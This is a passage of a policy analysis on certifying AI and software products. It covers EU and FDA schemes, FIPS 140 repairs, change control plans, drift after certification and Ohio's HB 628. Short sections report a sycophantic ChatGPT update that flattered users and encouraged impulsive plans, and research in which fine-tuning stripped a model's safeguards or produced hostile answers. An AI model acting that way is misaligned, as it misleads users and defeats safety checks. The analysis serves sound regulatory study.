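Shared requirements for common dangers could still improve the AI bills. Ohio's HB 628 lets each certifier propose its own measure of acceptable risk, so two certifiers could apply different standards to the same care assistant. The state could instead write one profile for medication errors, specifying which drugs to test, what counts as a dangerous dose and whether the assistant must be safe for patients who are alone.

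### Europe's new scheme

The European Union has kept assurance levels but replaced its countries' separate schemes with a common one, EUCC. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, and France's cybersecurity agency issued the first two about six weeks later, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. The old national schemes could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*. By August 2026, the register in *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, maintained by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, listed 74 certificates.

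EUCC certificates have two broad grades, "substantial" and "high", based on the depth of vulnerability testing. According to ENISA, products are also monitored while their certificates are valid, and vendors must follow procedures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. These requirements could help customers learn sooner that a newly discovered flaw affects them, though they would not have revealed EUCLEAK any earlier, since nobody knew about it.

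The scheme also lets private companies issue certificates, which makes supervising the certifiers more important. *Our First EUCC Certificate* reports that atsec's certification body issued its first certificate for a program that permanently erases files, at the "substantial" grade with level 2 assurance. The body can also issue some certificates at the "high" grade. It has approved two laboratories in the atsec group, in Sweden and Germany, to work with it. Both laboratories need outside accreditation and authorization, but they are much more closely tied to their certifier than an American laboratory is to the NSA.

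Viou (2026), who works for the security company Fortinet, writes in *EUCC* that the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act in January 2026 partly to make certification a practical way to simplify compliance with other rules. ENISA has also invited companies to join pilot evaluations that connect EUCC with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Simpler compliance could save vendors time and money, but it would not reduce their liability to injured people.

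## Certifying the company or the product: the FDA software pilot

A Common Criteria laboratory can take years to examine one version of a product, while many software companies release a new version every few weeks. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA explored another approach, called Precertification, for medical software. The agency would assess how a company worked, then review that company's products more lightly or not at all. It never precertified any company, and it concluded that it could not run such a program without a new law.

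### What a trusted company would have gained

The fullest description of the plan is the working model in FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019). The plan covered software that has a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. Developers change such software every few weeks or months, compared with every few months or years for physical devices, so traditional review can delay improvements and fixes. Much of what reviewers read describes how a company writes and tests its software, and those practices may be the same for all its products. The FDA proposed to examine the shared practices once.

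FDA staff, or eventually a private firm accredited by the agency, would spend two to five days on an "excellence appraisal" of the company. They would assess its product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which meant looking for problems and learning from users. The company would explain how it handled 12 subjects, such as risk management and outsourced work. It would also choose its own measures of success and report on them regularly, perhaps every quarter. A merger or a recurring safety problem could lead to another appraisal.

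The FDA did not intend the appraisal to be an audit. The company would choose which part of its business to have appraised, because divisions of a large company can work very differently. It could therefore put forward its best-run division, much as vendors could narrow the scope of a Common Criteria evaluation.

A company with good practices but a limited record would get Level 1 status, and one that had already sold and maintained products successfully would get Level 2. The FDA would sort products into four types by how serious the patient's condition was and how much a medical decision depended on the software. The proposed benefits for new products were as follows.

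| Risk of the product | Level 1 company | Level 2 company |
|---|---|---|
| Type IV (highest) | Lighter review | Lighter review |
| Type III | Lighter review | Lighter review |
| Type II | Lighter review | No review |
| Type I (lowest) | No review | No review |

Minor changes to any of these products would need no review.

The AI care assistant from the earlier examples supports the safe use of medicines, so it would have been a Type II product if the FDA had considered its patients' conditions serious but not critical. A Level 2 developer could then have released it without the FDA reviewing the doses it recommended. Even in a lighter review, the FDA would have examined the clinical data and the product's particular hazards, so a reviewer might have noticed the tenfold errors.

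The plan offered only regulatory relief. A patient injured by a precertified company's product could still have sued.

### Nine companies and two tests

In September 2017, the FDA chose nine participants from more than 100 interested companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It limited the pilot to nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get special approval before collecting the same information from ten or more people or companies.

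The FDA wanted large and small companies with different kinds of products, but it also considered their records of quality. This made sense for learning how good companies work, but it was a poor way to test whether an appraisal could identify bad ones, because an appraiser who trusted every applicant would have seemed as accurate as a careful one. Investigators tested Energy Star by submitting products that should have failed. A similar test of the pilot would have included companies known to have poor software practices.

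Nine companies were also too few to measure the appraisal's accuracy well. An appraisal that was wrong about 28% of companies would still have about a 5% chance of being right about all nine.

The FDA described its tests in a companion document, also called *Software Precertification Program* (2019). For the retrospective test, staff would take an application the agency had already reviewed and remove the parts an appraisal was supposed to replace. Reviewers would then say what else they needed to judge the product, and the team would check whether an appraisal could have supplied it.

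The prospective test would use new products. The FDA would appraise a volunteer company, which would then submit the usual full application. One team of reviewers would see only a shortened version and material from the appraisal, but could ask for missing sections. The agency would base its official decision on the full application, so the experiment could not put an unsafe product on the market.

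This was a sensible comparison, but the standard for success was weak. The FDA planned to consider its model confirmed once several applications had gone through without requiring further changes to it, but a model can still be wrong after it stops changing. The tests also compared one kind of review with another, so even perfect agreement between the two would not have shown that appraised companies' products hurt fewer patients.

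In mid-2019, the FDA reported that the retrospective test had succeeded. Reviewers generally said they could decide using the shortened application and a summary of an appraisal. But the summary was a mock-up based on visits to the pilot companies and public comments, and the result depended on the reviewers' own opinion of whether they had enough information. The test would have been more informative if it had included products the FDA had rejected, to see whether reviewers rejected them again.

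The appraisals took three or four days. Each team included at least a software expert, a clinical expert and specialists in product review, compliance and business operations. The FDA discussed plans with companies beforehand and helped them prepare. In September 2019, Jeff Shuren, the head of the agency's device center, told other countries' regulators that the agency needed to conduct and evaluate more appraisals before it could reach firm conclusions (Shuren 2019, *U.S. FDA Update*).

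The next results, in FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), were less encouraging. Reviewers differed in which of the hidden sections they needed to reach a decision comparable to one from an ordinary review. They found the documents linking a product's clinical evidence to its intended use essential. The agency had also begun to replace site visits with material that companies sent in advance, partly because of Covid-19, and thought this could work.

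It is hard to tell how much testing these findings were based on. The agency had invited other companies to volunteer, but FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* said that the number and type of companies beyond the original nine were unclear.

### The 250 indicators and metrics

The FDA also collected the measures that companies use to monitor their own software. Drawing on the pilot, a public workshop, written comments and published research, it identified 250 indicators and metrics. Many overlapped, because companies had different names and formulas for similar things. According to the final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency sorted them into nine categories:

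- complaints;
- data quality;
- defects;
- device activations and user adherence;
- regression testing, which means repeating tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken;
- releases;
- rollbacks, or returns to an earlier version;
- services;
- security.

These measures can show that a company is losing control of its software. If an update to the care assistant caused many regression tests to fail, the developer would have an early warning. The FDA found that it learned more from such figures than from a company's written procedures. This improves on the EPA's Performance Track, which relied largely on an application form.

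The measures would work less well as pass marks. One formula divides critical defects by all reported defects. A company with 5 critical defects out of 50 scores 10%. If its staff also log 50 spelling mistakes, the score falls to 5%, although the product is no safer.

Complaints per product sold can mislead too. A patient who takes ten times her prescribed dose because the assistant told her to may never realize the advice was wrong, so she won't complain. In one of the working model's examples, a company that wanted to persuade more people to use its software tracked the ratio of positive to negative comments after introducing a new feature. Comments about an assistant could be mostly positive even if it gave patients the wrong dose, as long as it explained the dose clearly.

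In 2020 the FDA acknowledged that it had found it harder to identify measures of health benefits than measures of how well companies managed risks. None of the nine categories in the final report directly measures whether patients became healthier.

### What the FDA concluded

The final report describes several problems with the pilot. The FDA set no criteria or indicators before the early appraisals because it did not want to restrict their design too soon. As a result, it found that the results were not as specific as it needed for regulatory decisions. It said any routine program would have to define in advance what appraisers should look for and use specially trained teams.

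The form of the results also caused difficulties. The retrospective test suggested giving reviewers either a brief statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further checks, or an account detailed enough to examine closely. Summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered. Lenz (2022), in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, points out that a detailed account might take as much work as the documents it was meant to replace.

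Few devices were available for testing because the pilot had only nine participants and the FDA had limited the formal pilot to its De Novo process, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. When the FDA authorizes a device this way, it can set special requirements that also apply to later devices of the same type. A requirement designed for a pilot company could therefore have applied to competitors that had never joined.

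The FDA concluded that it needed further work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone could replace a product review. For moderate-risk devices, it found that appraisals could not always replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity, which it considered particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices.

The wording leaves open whether an appraisal could replace those reviews for some moderate-risk devices. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, went further, suggesting that the FDA might have confirmed that moderate-risk devices need review before sale. On either reading, the agency had no basis for the 2019 table's proposal to let every Level 2 company skip review of its Type II products.

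Finally, the FDA said it could not practically implement the model under existing law. It could not require participants to provide more information than the law already demanded, although they had volunteered a great deal. It said Congress would have to change the law before a new system could work, but it did not ask for specific new powers.

### Did the idea fail, or only the test?

The legal obstacles and the shortage of devices prevented a proper test of appraising companies, so they are not evidence against the idea. The missing criteria were partly a design mistake that a second pilot could correct, though writing common criteria would probably be difficult, given the 250 overlapping measures. The FDA said that appraisals would have to balance standardization with the different ways companies develop software.

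The conclusion about clinical and cybersecurity reviews counts against the most ambitious version of the idea. The FDA based it on how much medical devices differ in their purposes and technology, and a larger pilot would not remove those differences. But the conclusion is the judgment of experienced reviewers, and there are no published figures on how often they would have made a wrong decision.

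A more modest version of the idea survived. The FDA found that it could consider information about a company's development process once and use it for several products. It suggested that a strong appraisal could reduce the need for individual reviews and let reviewers focus the remaining ones on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other matters that no appraisal can cover.

The pilot did not establish whether companies that do well in appraisals make safer products. The 2019 test plan treated this as an open question, since a close correlation would have supported using appraisals in place of some product evidence. The final report assumes that consistent and rigorous processes result in safe and effective software. The Common Criteria scheme rests on a similar assumption.

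Steve Silverman, who once directed compliance for the FDA's device center, thinks the idea deserves another attempt. He argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that software changes too often for a system designed around fixed products. He blames the pilot's disappointing results on the agency's limited powers and its failure to involve Congress. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith complained to the FDA in a 2018 letter that the pilot exceeded the agency's authority. Silverman says this led the agency to adopt the narrower De Novo approach.

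Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents medical device companies, agrees that the FDA lacked the authority to run the program but is more critical of the agency. Al-Faruque (2022) reports in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that Thompson warned the FDA about the problem early on and thought it had wasted years on something it should have known it could not do. He also blamed the industry for encouraging the agency. Thompson supports developing some new route to market for software, and he preferred another FDA idea, approving a company's plan for future changes in advance, partly because the agency could already do much of this under existing law.

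Thompson was also concerned that the FDA might ask Congress for too much discretion, which is a real difficulty with certifying companies. A regulator can measure how often a product gives the wrong dose, but whether a company has a "culture of quality" is largely a matter of opinion, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that opinion wrong.

Appraisals also favor established companies, which have more data to show. The FDA tried to address this by creating Level 1 for newcomers. But a new company with a Type II product would still have had to wait for a review that its Level 2 competitors could skip.

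### What the FDA has considered since

The FDA's page on the project, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, marks the pilot as complete and names no successor. Silverman reported that the agency had passed responsibility for the idea to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a private organization the FDA sponsors, but he did not expect Congress to act soon.

The agency has since returned to the underlying problem because of generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the paper proposes to classify a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.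 The Chamber, a business federation, broadly supported this. Both criteria concern the device, whereas Precertification would also have considered the company's record.

The care assistant would probably rank high on both, because it advises patients at home with no professional checking the dose, and a mistake can put someone in hospital.

By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The old question of the agency's authority has also returned, with some legal experts doubting how far its powers extend over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

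Meanwhile, the government has let some medical AI products reach patients first and allowed their makers to prove safety later, an arrangement described in Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). Like Precertification, it relies on evidence from actual use. The quality of that evidence matters more here because patients are exposed before the FDA has authorized the product.

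Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA when Precertification began, has proposed something narrower. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He thinks the government should neither leave these models unregulated nor treat them as commercial devices. His proposal takes account of who makes and uses the software, but it would not let companies in general earn exemption from product reviews.

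### What each certificate can tell a patient

The case for certifying companies is strongest when they sell many products and update them often. Suppose appraising a company costs $400,000 and examining a product costs $100,000. A developer that updates ten products every month would pay $12 million a year to have every update examined, 30 times the cost of the appraisal. A startup that launches one product and updates it twice in its first year would pay $300,000 for three examinations, $100,000 less than the appraisal.

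An appraisal can also provide information that a product examination cannot. If the care assistant passes a test of its doses today, the examiner learns little about how its developer will respond when a patient reports a strange answer next month. An appraiser could look at how the developer handled earlier complaints and how quickly it withdrew faulty updates.

But even well-run companies sometimes make products that injure patients. Suppose 5% of products from well-run companies have a dangerous fault, compared with 20% of those from careless companies, and examining a product catches 80% of these faults.

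| Dangerous faults per 100 products | Without a product examination | After a product examination |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 5 | 1 |
| Careless companies | 20 | 4 |

In this example, an examined product from a careless company is slightly safer than an unexamined product from a well-run one. If the examination caught fewer than 75% of the faults, the unexamined product would be safer. The choice between the two certificates therefore depends partly on how well examiners can find faults in a product and how strongly good management predicts safe products. The FDA pilot provided almost no evidence about management, but it provided some about examining products, because reviewers found that they still needed clinical data about each one.

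Using both certificates would produce the best result in the table, since the regulator could turn away careless companies and examine the products of the rest, but it would also cost the most. The FDA suggested a thorough appraisal of the company followed by shorter product reviews to reduce that cost. A regulator can save even more by letting a trusted company's employees do some of the examining, as American aviation officials did with Boeing, but the regulator then depends on the company's honesty as well as its competence.

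Whether to certify the company or the product matters more when the reward is liability relief. If a certifier wrongly approves one version of the care assistant and the law gives that version immunity, patients lose their claims over that version. If the certifier wrongly approves the whole company, patients could lose their claims over everything it sells, including products it invents after the certifier's visit.

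### Certificates for AI companies and AI products

The best-known AI certificate for organizations is ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic and Google hold. To earn it, a company defines which of its activities the certificate will cover, assesses their risks and possible effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside certifier checks that the company has these processes and that staff follow them, usually returning every year and repeating the full assessment every three years.

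The standard sets no limit on how often an AI product can be wrong, so the care assistant's developer could pass even if its tests had missed the tenfold error. The certificate is still useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a supplier keeps records and has someone in charge of risks.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025, comes closer to certifying a product. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents. AIUC-1 includes requirements for company policies, but it also calls for outside testers to try to make the agent give false or harmful answers, and to repeat their tests at least every three months.

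| Question about the care assistant | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have a process for managing risks? | Yes, this is the main subject | Partly covered |
| Has an outsider tested the assistant's answers? | Not required | Required |
| Has an outsider tested blood thinner doses? | Not required | Only if the testers include them |

Even a product certificate may miss the fault that hurts the patient. A general test for false answers could include thousands of questions but none about blood thinners, and passing it might make the developer less likely to look for errors about those drugs. A certificate for medical use would need its own list of drugs, doses and types of patient.

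The 2025 amendments that limited certification under SB 813 to specific AI models and applications were sensible. Without them, a developer could have been presumed to have taken reasonable care with a new product that no certifier had examined. The enacted law returns to internal controls, but this does less damage than it would have with the bill's presumption, because the law offers so little protection from liability.

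Ohio's HB 628 fits the FDA's findings better because it ties its much stronger presumption to a verified product and risk. But if the developer updates the care assistant every week, the certifier will have to decide how much the assistant can change before the original verification no longer applies.

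## Changes to a product after it is certified

A certifier examines a product at one point in time, but people use it for months or years afterward. Drift is the growing difference between the product in use and the version the certifier examined.

The AI care assistant from the earlier examples could drift in three ways. Its developer could update it, so that it gives different advice from the version the certifier tested. A hospital could start offering it to patients with kidney disease, who need lower doses of many drugs, although the certifier had tested it only for patients with healthy kidneys. Or researchers could discover a way of phrasing questions that makes the assistant ignore the prescription, even if the assistant and its patients stay the same. The original test would then be obsolete, as happened to the tests of Infineon's chips when Roche showed how to clone a YubiKey.

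A rule against updates would keep the product as it was when certified, but it would also stop the developer from fixing newly discovered faults. Makers of certified encryption software have faced this problem for years.

### Repairing certified encryption software

FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the software and hardware that encrypt data and protect secret keys. Federal agencies must use modules that a joint US and Canadian program has validated (its term for certified). An accredited laboratory tests the module, the program's staff review the laboratory's report, and the certificate names the exact version tested.

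If the maker later repairs a security flaw, the original version keeps its validation but the repaired one has none, because no laboratory has tested the new code, according to *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) from NIST, the US standards institute that helps run the program. An agency must then choose between obeying the purchasing rule and removing a known weakness. NIST strongly recommends installing the repair and having a laboratory test it quickly, but leaves the decision to each organization because the program has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

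Validating one module of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many websites and devices use, took more than 14 months. The OpenSSL project submitted the module on December 29, 2023 (OpenSSL, 2024) and received the certificate on March 11, 2025 (NIST, *Certificate #4985*, 2025).

By then the module had a publicly known flaw, which Red Hat's *CVE-2024-13176 openssl* (2025) listed on January 20. The time needed to create certain digital signatures changed by about 300 billionths of a second when part of a secret number was zero. Like EUCLEAK, this could help an attacker work out a secret key. OSV's *CVE-2024-13176* rates the severity as low because the attacker would need to be on the same computer or have a very fast connection to it.

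The certificate covers version 3.1.2, but OpenSSL fixed the flaw in version 3.1.8. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* recommends that customers who stay with the certified version avoid creating these signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data center. That preserves the certificate, but every customer has to learn about the flaw and follow the advice.

The same page lists 57 flaws found in OpenSSL since the release of version 3.1.2. Only six of them were inside a FIPS module, and one of those affected only a later version. The module is a small part of the library, and under the maker's OpenSSL support policy, customers can keep it unchanged while updating the software around it.

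An AI developer could try something similar. The care assistant could use a large model to talk to patients and a separate, simple program to check every dose against the prescription. A laboratory could certify the dose checker, and the developer could update the model freely. This would work only if every dose had to go through the checker. The checker also wouldn't catch bad advice that doesn't involve a number, such as telling a patient that her bleeding is harmless.

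### Why makers leave certified code alone

The FIPS program has a faster process for reviewing fixes to known flaws. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), a laboratory confirms that the maker changed only what was needed to fix the flaw, then tests the affected functions and repeats a fixed set of general tests.

Other updates can avoid a full validation if they change less than 30% of the module's security features in each of several categories. For example, a maker that changes two of its ten approved security services has changed 20% of that category. Counting changes makes the rule predictable but is a poor way to measure risk, because a mistake in one service can do more damage than careful changes to five.

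Once the program has certified a repair through the fast route, the flawed version normally loses its validation. The maker can keep the old version valid by showing that customers can avoid the flaw if they follow the module's written security policy. Withdrawing validation from the flawed version protects customers, but it gives some makers a reason not to apply, because certifying a repair this way may force all their customers to upgrade, while doing nothing may let them keep their certificate.

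Common Criteria classifies changes as minor or major by their likely effect on security. The vendor writes a report analyzing the impact of its changes. If the certification body agrees that they are minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate without another evaluation. A major change requires a new evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse some of its earlier work. Adding a minor update to the certificate does not involve testing the product against attacks discovered since the original evaluation, so a certificate can cover the latest version of a product even when its security testing is out of date.

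Delays make repairs even less attractive. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec, reports that the wait for government review under the current version of FIPS 140 reached 728 days in May 2024. Delays had shortened by October 2025, when *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025) estimated that a typical validation at the lowest security level took about a year, of which testing took only two to four months. About 15 people worked on the whole program, and 236 modules were in its review process.

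A more recent case fits this estimate. A module written for the Go programming language waited 200 days for a reviewer, then spent 105 days in review and about 40 more in final checks and comments, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The module's next version was already in the queue when Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced the certificate.

Slow reviews also keep new protections out of certified products. In October 2025, OpenSSL submitted a module with encryption designed to resist quantum computers (OpenSSL, 2025), and the program was still reviewing it the following August.

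NIST is trying to speed up its validation of cryptographic modules. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that let laboratories submit their evidence in a standard format, so that software can detect an incomplete application immediately. NIST has been introducing these tools during 2026, according to its *Executive Summary* of the project. They should save time on paperwork, but people still have to judge the evidence.

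In Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, security engineer Ryan Hurst reports that 324 of 415 recently validated modules (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. Hurst argues that certified code stays the same while attackers get better tools, including AI, for finding its flaws.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these certificates were new and their makers may have had nothing to repair yet. It also doesn't show how many modules had known flaws. But makers may plausibly avoid repairs because, as a reader named Peter Hesse pointed out, changing the code means paying for another validation and waiting a year or more.

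### Letting repairs run ahead of the certificate

FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reduced this penalty in January 2025. It now generally prefers patched but unvalidated software to validated software with a known flaw (FedRAMP, 2025). A cloud company can use the latest patches to a validated module as long as it documents what it is running. It must also keep evidence that each major new version was submitted to the validation program within six months of release.

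The policy allows exceptions. If another safeguard already blocks the flaw, the validated version may be safer, because new code can contain mistakes that a laboratory would have found.

Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes encryption software, responded by offering customers fixes to its certified modules as soon as they were ready. This is only one maker's response, but it suggests that the old rules had been delaying some fixes.

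FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) still lets companies use repairs before they are validated. A note added in October clarifies that this does not cover new encryption algorithms, because no laboratory has tested them as part of the module.

Legislators could borrow this distinction between repairs and new functions. The care assistant's developer could correct its blood thinner doses immediately and have the correction tested afterwards, but would need a test before adding advice about insulin. The distinction is harder to apply to AI than to encryption, because retraining a model to correct one answer can change its answers to other questions.

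### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA has a different solution for medical devices that use AI. When a company applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it expects to make later. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. Thompson, the device lawyer, preferred this approach to Precertification.

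The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The guidance also covers labeling, quality systems, and which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

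A plan for the care assistant might read as follows:

- **Intended change:** Retrain the model every three months on new prescriptions for the 40 drugs it already covers.
- **Method:** Test each new version on 30,000 prescriptions that the developer has kept out of training, including 1,000 for blood thinners. Release it only if it makes no tenfold errors and no more small errors than the version it replaces.
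- **Effects:** Retraining could improve doses for common drugs and worsen them for rare ones, so report the results for each drug separately, and restore the old version if a serious error appears.

This plan would not cover giving advice for children or replacing the underlying general-purpose model. The FDA would also need to check whether the proposed test was large enough. Even if a new version made no errors on 1,000 blood thinner prescriptions, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

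A change control plan is much narrower than Precertification, since the agency reviews the product, the intended changes and the test. But the company still runs that test and decides whether the new version passes, so the plan relies on the company's honesty. Plans also do little about new uses or newly discovered attacks, which a company can't list in advance.

Recall records give some idea of how soon problems appear. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, so a certifier that checked products only once a year would often do so after the recall.

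These figures don't separate faults that existed at authorization from faults that an update introduced. We also can't use them to judge whether change control plans make devices safer, because few of these devices had one.

### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

General-purpose AI models can change in ways their developers neither planned nor noticed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

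OpenAI later said that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

A similar update could make the care assistant more dangerous. If a patient insisted that her doctor had prescribed 10 milligrams, a more agreeable model would be more likely to confirm it. A certifier that repeated its original test, using neutral questions about doses, might find nothing wrong. Repeating a test after every update is not enough if the test doesn't cover the behavior that changed.

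GPT-4o's history also shows how quickly a one-year certificate issued on the day OpenAI launched the model could have become outdated.

| Date | Weeks since certification | What happened in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | 0 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| Early August 2024 | 12 | A new version replaces it |
| November 20, 2024 | 27 | Update to its writing and handling of files |
| January 29, 2025 | 37 | Update to its knowledge, mathematics and image analysis |
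| March 27, 2025 | 45 | Update to how it follows instructions and writes code |
| April 25, 2025 | 50 | The sycophantic update |
| April 28, 2025 | 50 | OpenAI starts to withdraw that update |
| May 13, 2025 | 52 | The certificate expires |

The certified version would have been the one in general use for about 12 of the 52 weeks. The sycophantic update would have been released and withdrawn while the certificate was still valid.

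Companies that build products on OpenAI's models have more control than ChatGPT's users, because they can often choose a dated version that stays the same until OpenAI retires it. The care assistant's developer could have a dated version certified and move to a newer one only after another examination, but this would also delay improvements.

### Small amounts of training with wide effects

A company can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune the care assistant to use the hospital's own terms and procedures. Experiments suggest that a certifier should not treat this as a minor adjustment, even if the hospital does.

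Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

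The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers selected, so the rate of misbehavior in ordinary use could differ. But the comparison shows that a certifier can't choose which tests to repeat from the subject of the new training data alone. If a hospital fine-tunes the care assistant on appointment letters, the certifier should still retest it on doses.

### Expiry dates, triggers, reports and monitoring

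An expiry date is the simplest way to limit drift. It forces a new examination even if nobody has reported a problem, which helps against attacks discovered since the last test. FIPS certificates normally last five years, so the Go module's is valid until April 2031, according to NIST's *Certificate #5247*. That is far too long for an AI product that changes every week. A shorter period would help only if the certifier carried out the new examination, which TRUSTe often failed to do.

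A trigger requires re-testing after a particular event, such as a new underlying model, fine-tuning, or a new group of patients. It is difficult to decide which changes are important enough to require a re-test. Suppose the care assistant's developer releases 52 updates a year. Six are major, each with a 5% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, and 46 are minor, each with a 0.5% chance. A re-test costs $100,000 and catches 80% of these faults.

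| Policy | Yearly cost | Chance that at least one dangerous fault reaches patients |
|---|---|---|
| No re-tests | $0 | 42% |
| Re-test major updates | $600,000 | 25% |
| Re-test every update | $5.2 million | 10% |

Re-testing the six major updates removes about half of the avoidable risk for about an eighth of the full cost. But the minor updates together still pose a substantial risk, even though each seems safe enough to ignore. A sensible compromise would be to run a cheap automated test on every update and save the full examination for major ones. The FIPS program already has automated tests for encryption algorithms, and according to FedRAMP's policy, makers can run them for each release.

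Incident reports can reveal faults that no test checked for, as long as somebody notices them. ChatGPT's users noticed that it was flattering them and complained within days, but a patient may not notice a wrong dose.

Continuous monitoring is the best of these remedies for detecting a change in use, and it does not depend on patients noticing. If questions about children rose from 1% to 15% of the care assistant's conversations, a certifier with access to the records could see that its original test no longer matched the assistant's users. But monitoring costs more than waiting for complaints, and it can't find an attack that nobody has used yet.

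### Ohio's duty to disclose changes

HB 628, the bill before the Ohio General Assembly, combines several of these remedies. It requires every certifier to propose rules that make developers or deployers disclose incidents, newly detected risks and material changes to a product's risks. The bill specifically includes risks that arise from fine-tuning or modifying a model after verification. A company that hides such a change can lose the bill's presumption against liability.

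The bill also lets the attorney general revoke a certifier's license if new technology makes the certifier's testing methods obsolete. This pressures certifiers to keep up with new attacks, although someone in the attorney general's office would have to know enough about the technology to recognize an obsolete method.

The duty to disclose has three weaknesses. The bill does not define a "material" change or set a deadline for reporting one, so each certifier would propose its own rules. The duty also depends on the developer's judgment. A developer in OpenAI's position in April 2025 might honestly have decided there was nothing to report, since its standard tests had found no problem.

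Disclosing a change also doesn't suspend the legal protection, and verifications under the bill don't expire. A developer could replace the care assistant's underlying model on Monday and tell the certifier the same day. If the new model gave a patient a tenfold overdose on Tuesday, she could still face the full presumption, even though no outsider had tested that model.

The third weakness concerns changes made by someone other than the developer. If a hospital fine-tuned the assistant and told nobody, its silence could help the patient overcome the presumption in a claim against the hospital, but not in a claim against the developer. For that claim, she would have to argue that the altered assistant was no longer the product the certifier had verified, and the bill does not settle that question.

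Legislators could fix much of this by limiting the presumption to the version the certifier tested, plus any changes made under a plan it approved in advance. Ordinary liability would apply to any other update until the certifier had examined it.

They would need an exception for urgent repairs. Otherwise, a developer that discovered tenfold errors would lose its protection by correcting them, which would recreate the FIPS problem with lawsuits in place of purchasing rules. The law could let a repaired version keep the presumption for, say, 60 days if the developer disclosed the repair on the day of release. The exception should not cover injuries that the repair causes, so that the developer still has a reason to test it properly.

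## Investigations of certified products that caused harm

An accident investigation can show how a dangerous product passed its examination, including which test nobody ran and who knew about the danger, but not how often examinations fail. Suppose one certifier approves 1,000 products and 5 cause disasters, while another approves 1,000 and 50 do. Every disaster report about either certifier will describe a failed check, so the reports alone won't show which certifier is better. Investigators also usually find an engineer who worried about the part that failed, but engineers on safe projects write worried emails too, so hindsight can make a warning seem more significant than it was.

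### How Boeing came to check its own airplane

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before US airlines can carry passengers in it, but it lets manufacturers do part of the work. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. They know the airplane better than most outsiders could, but their employer wants to sell it.

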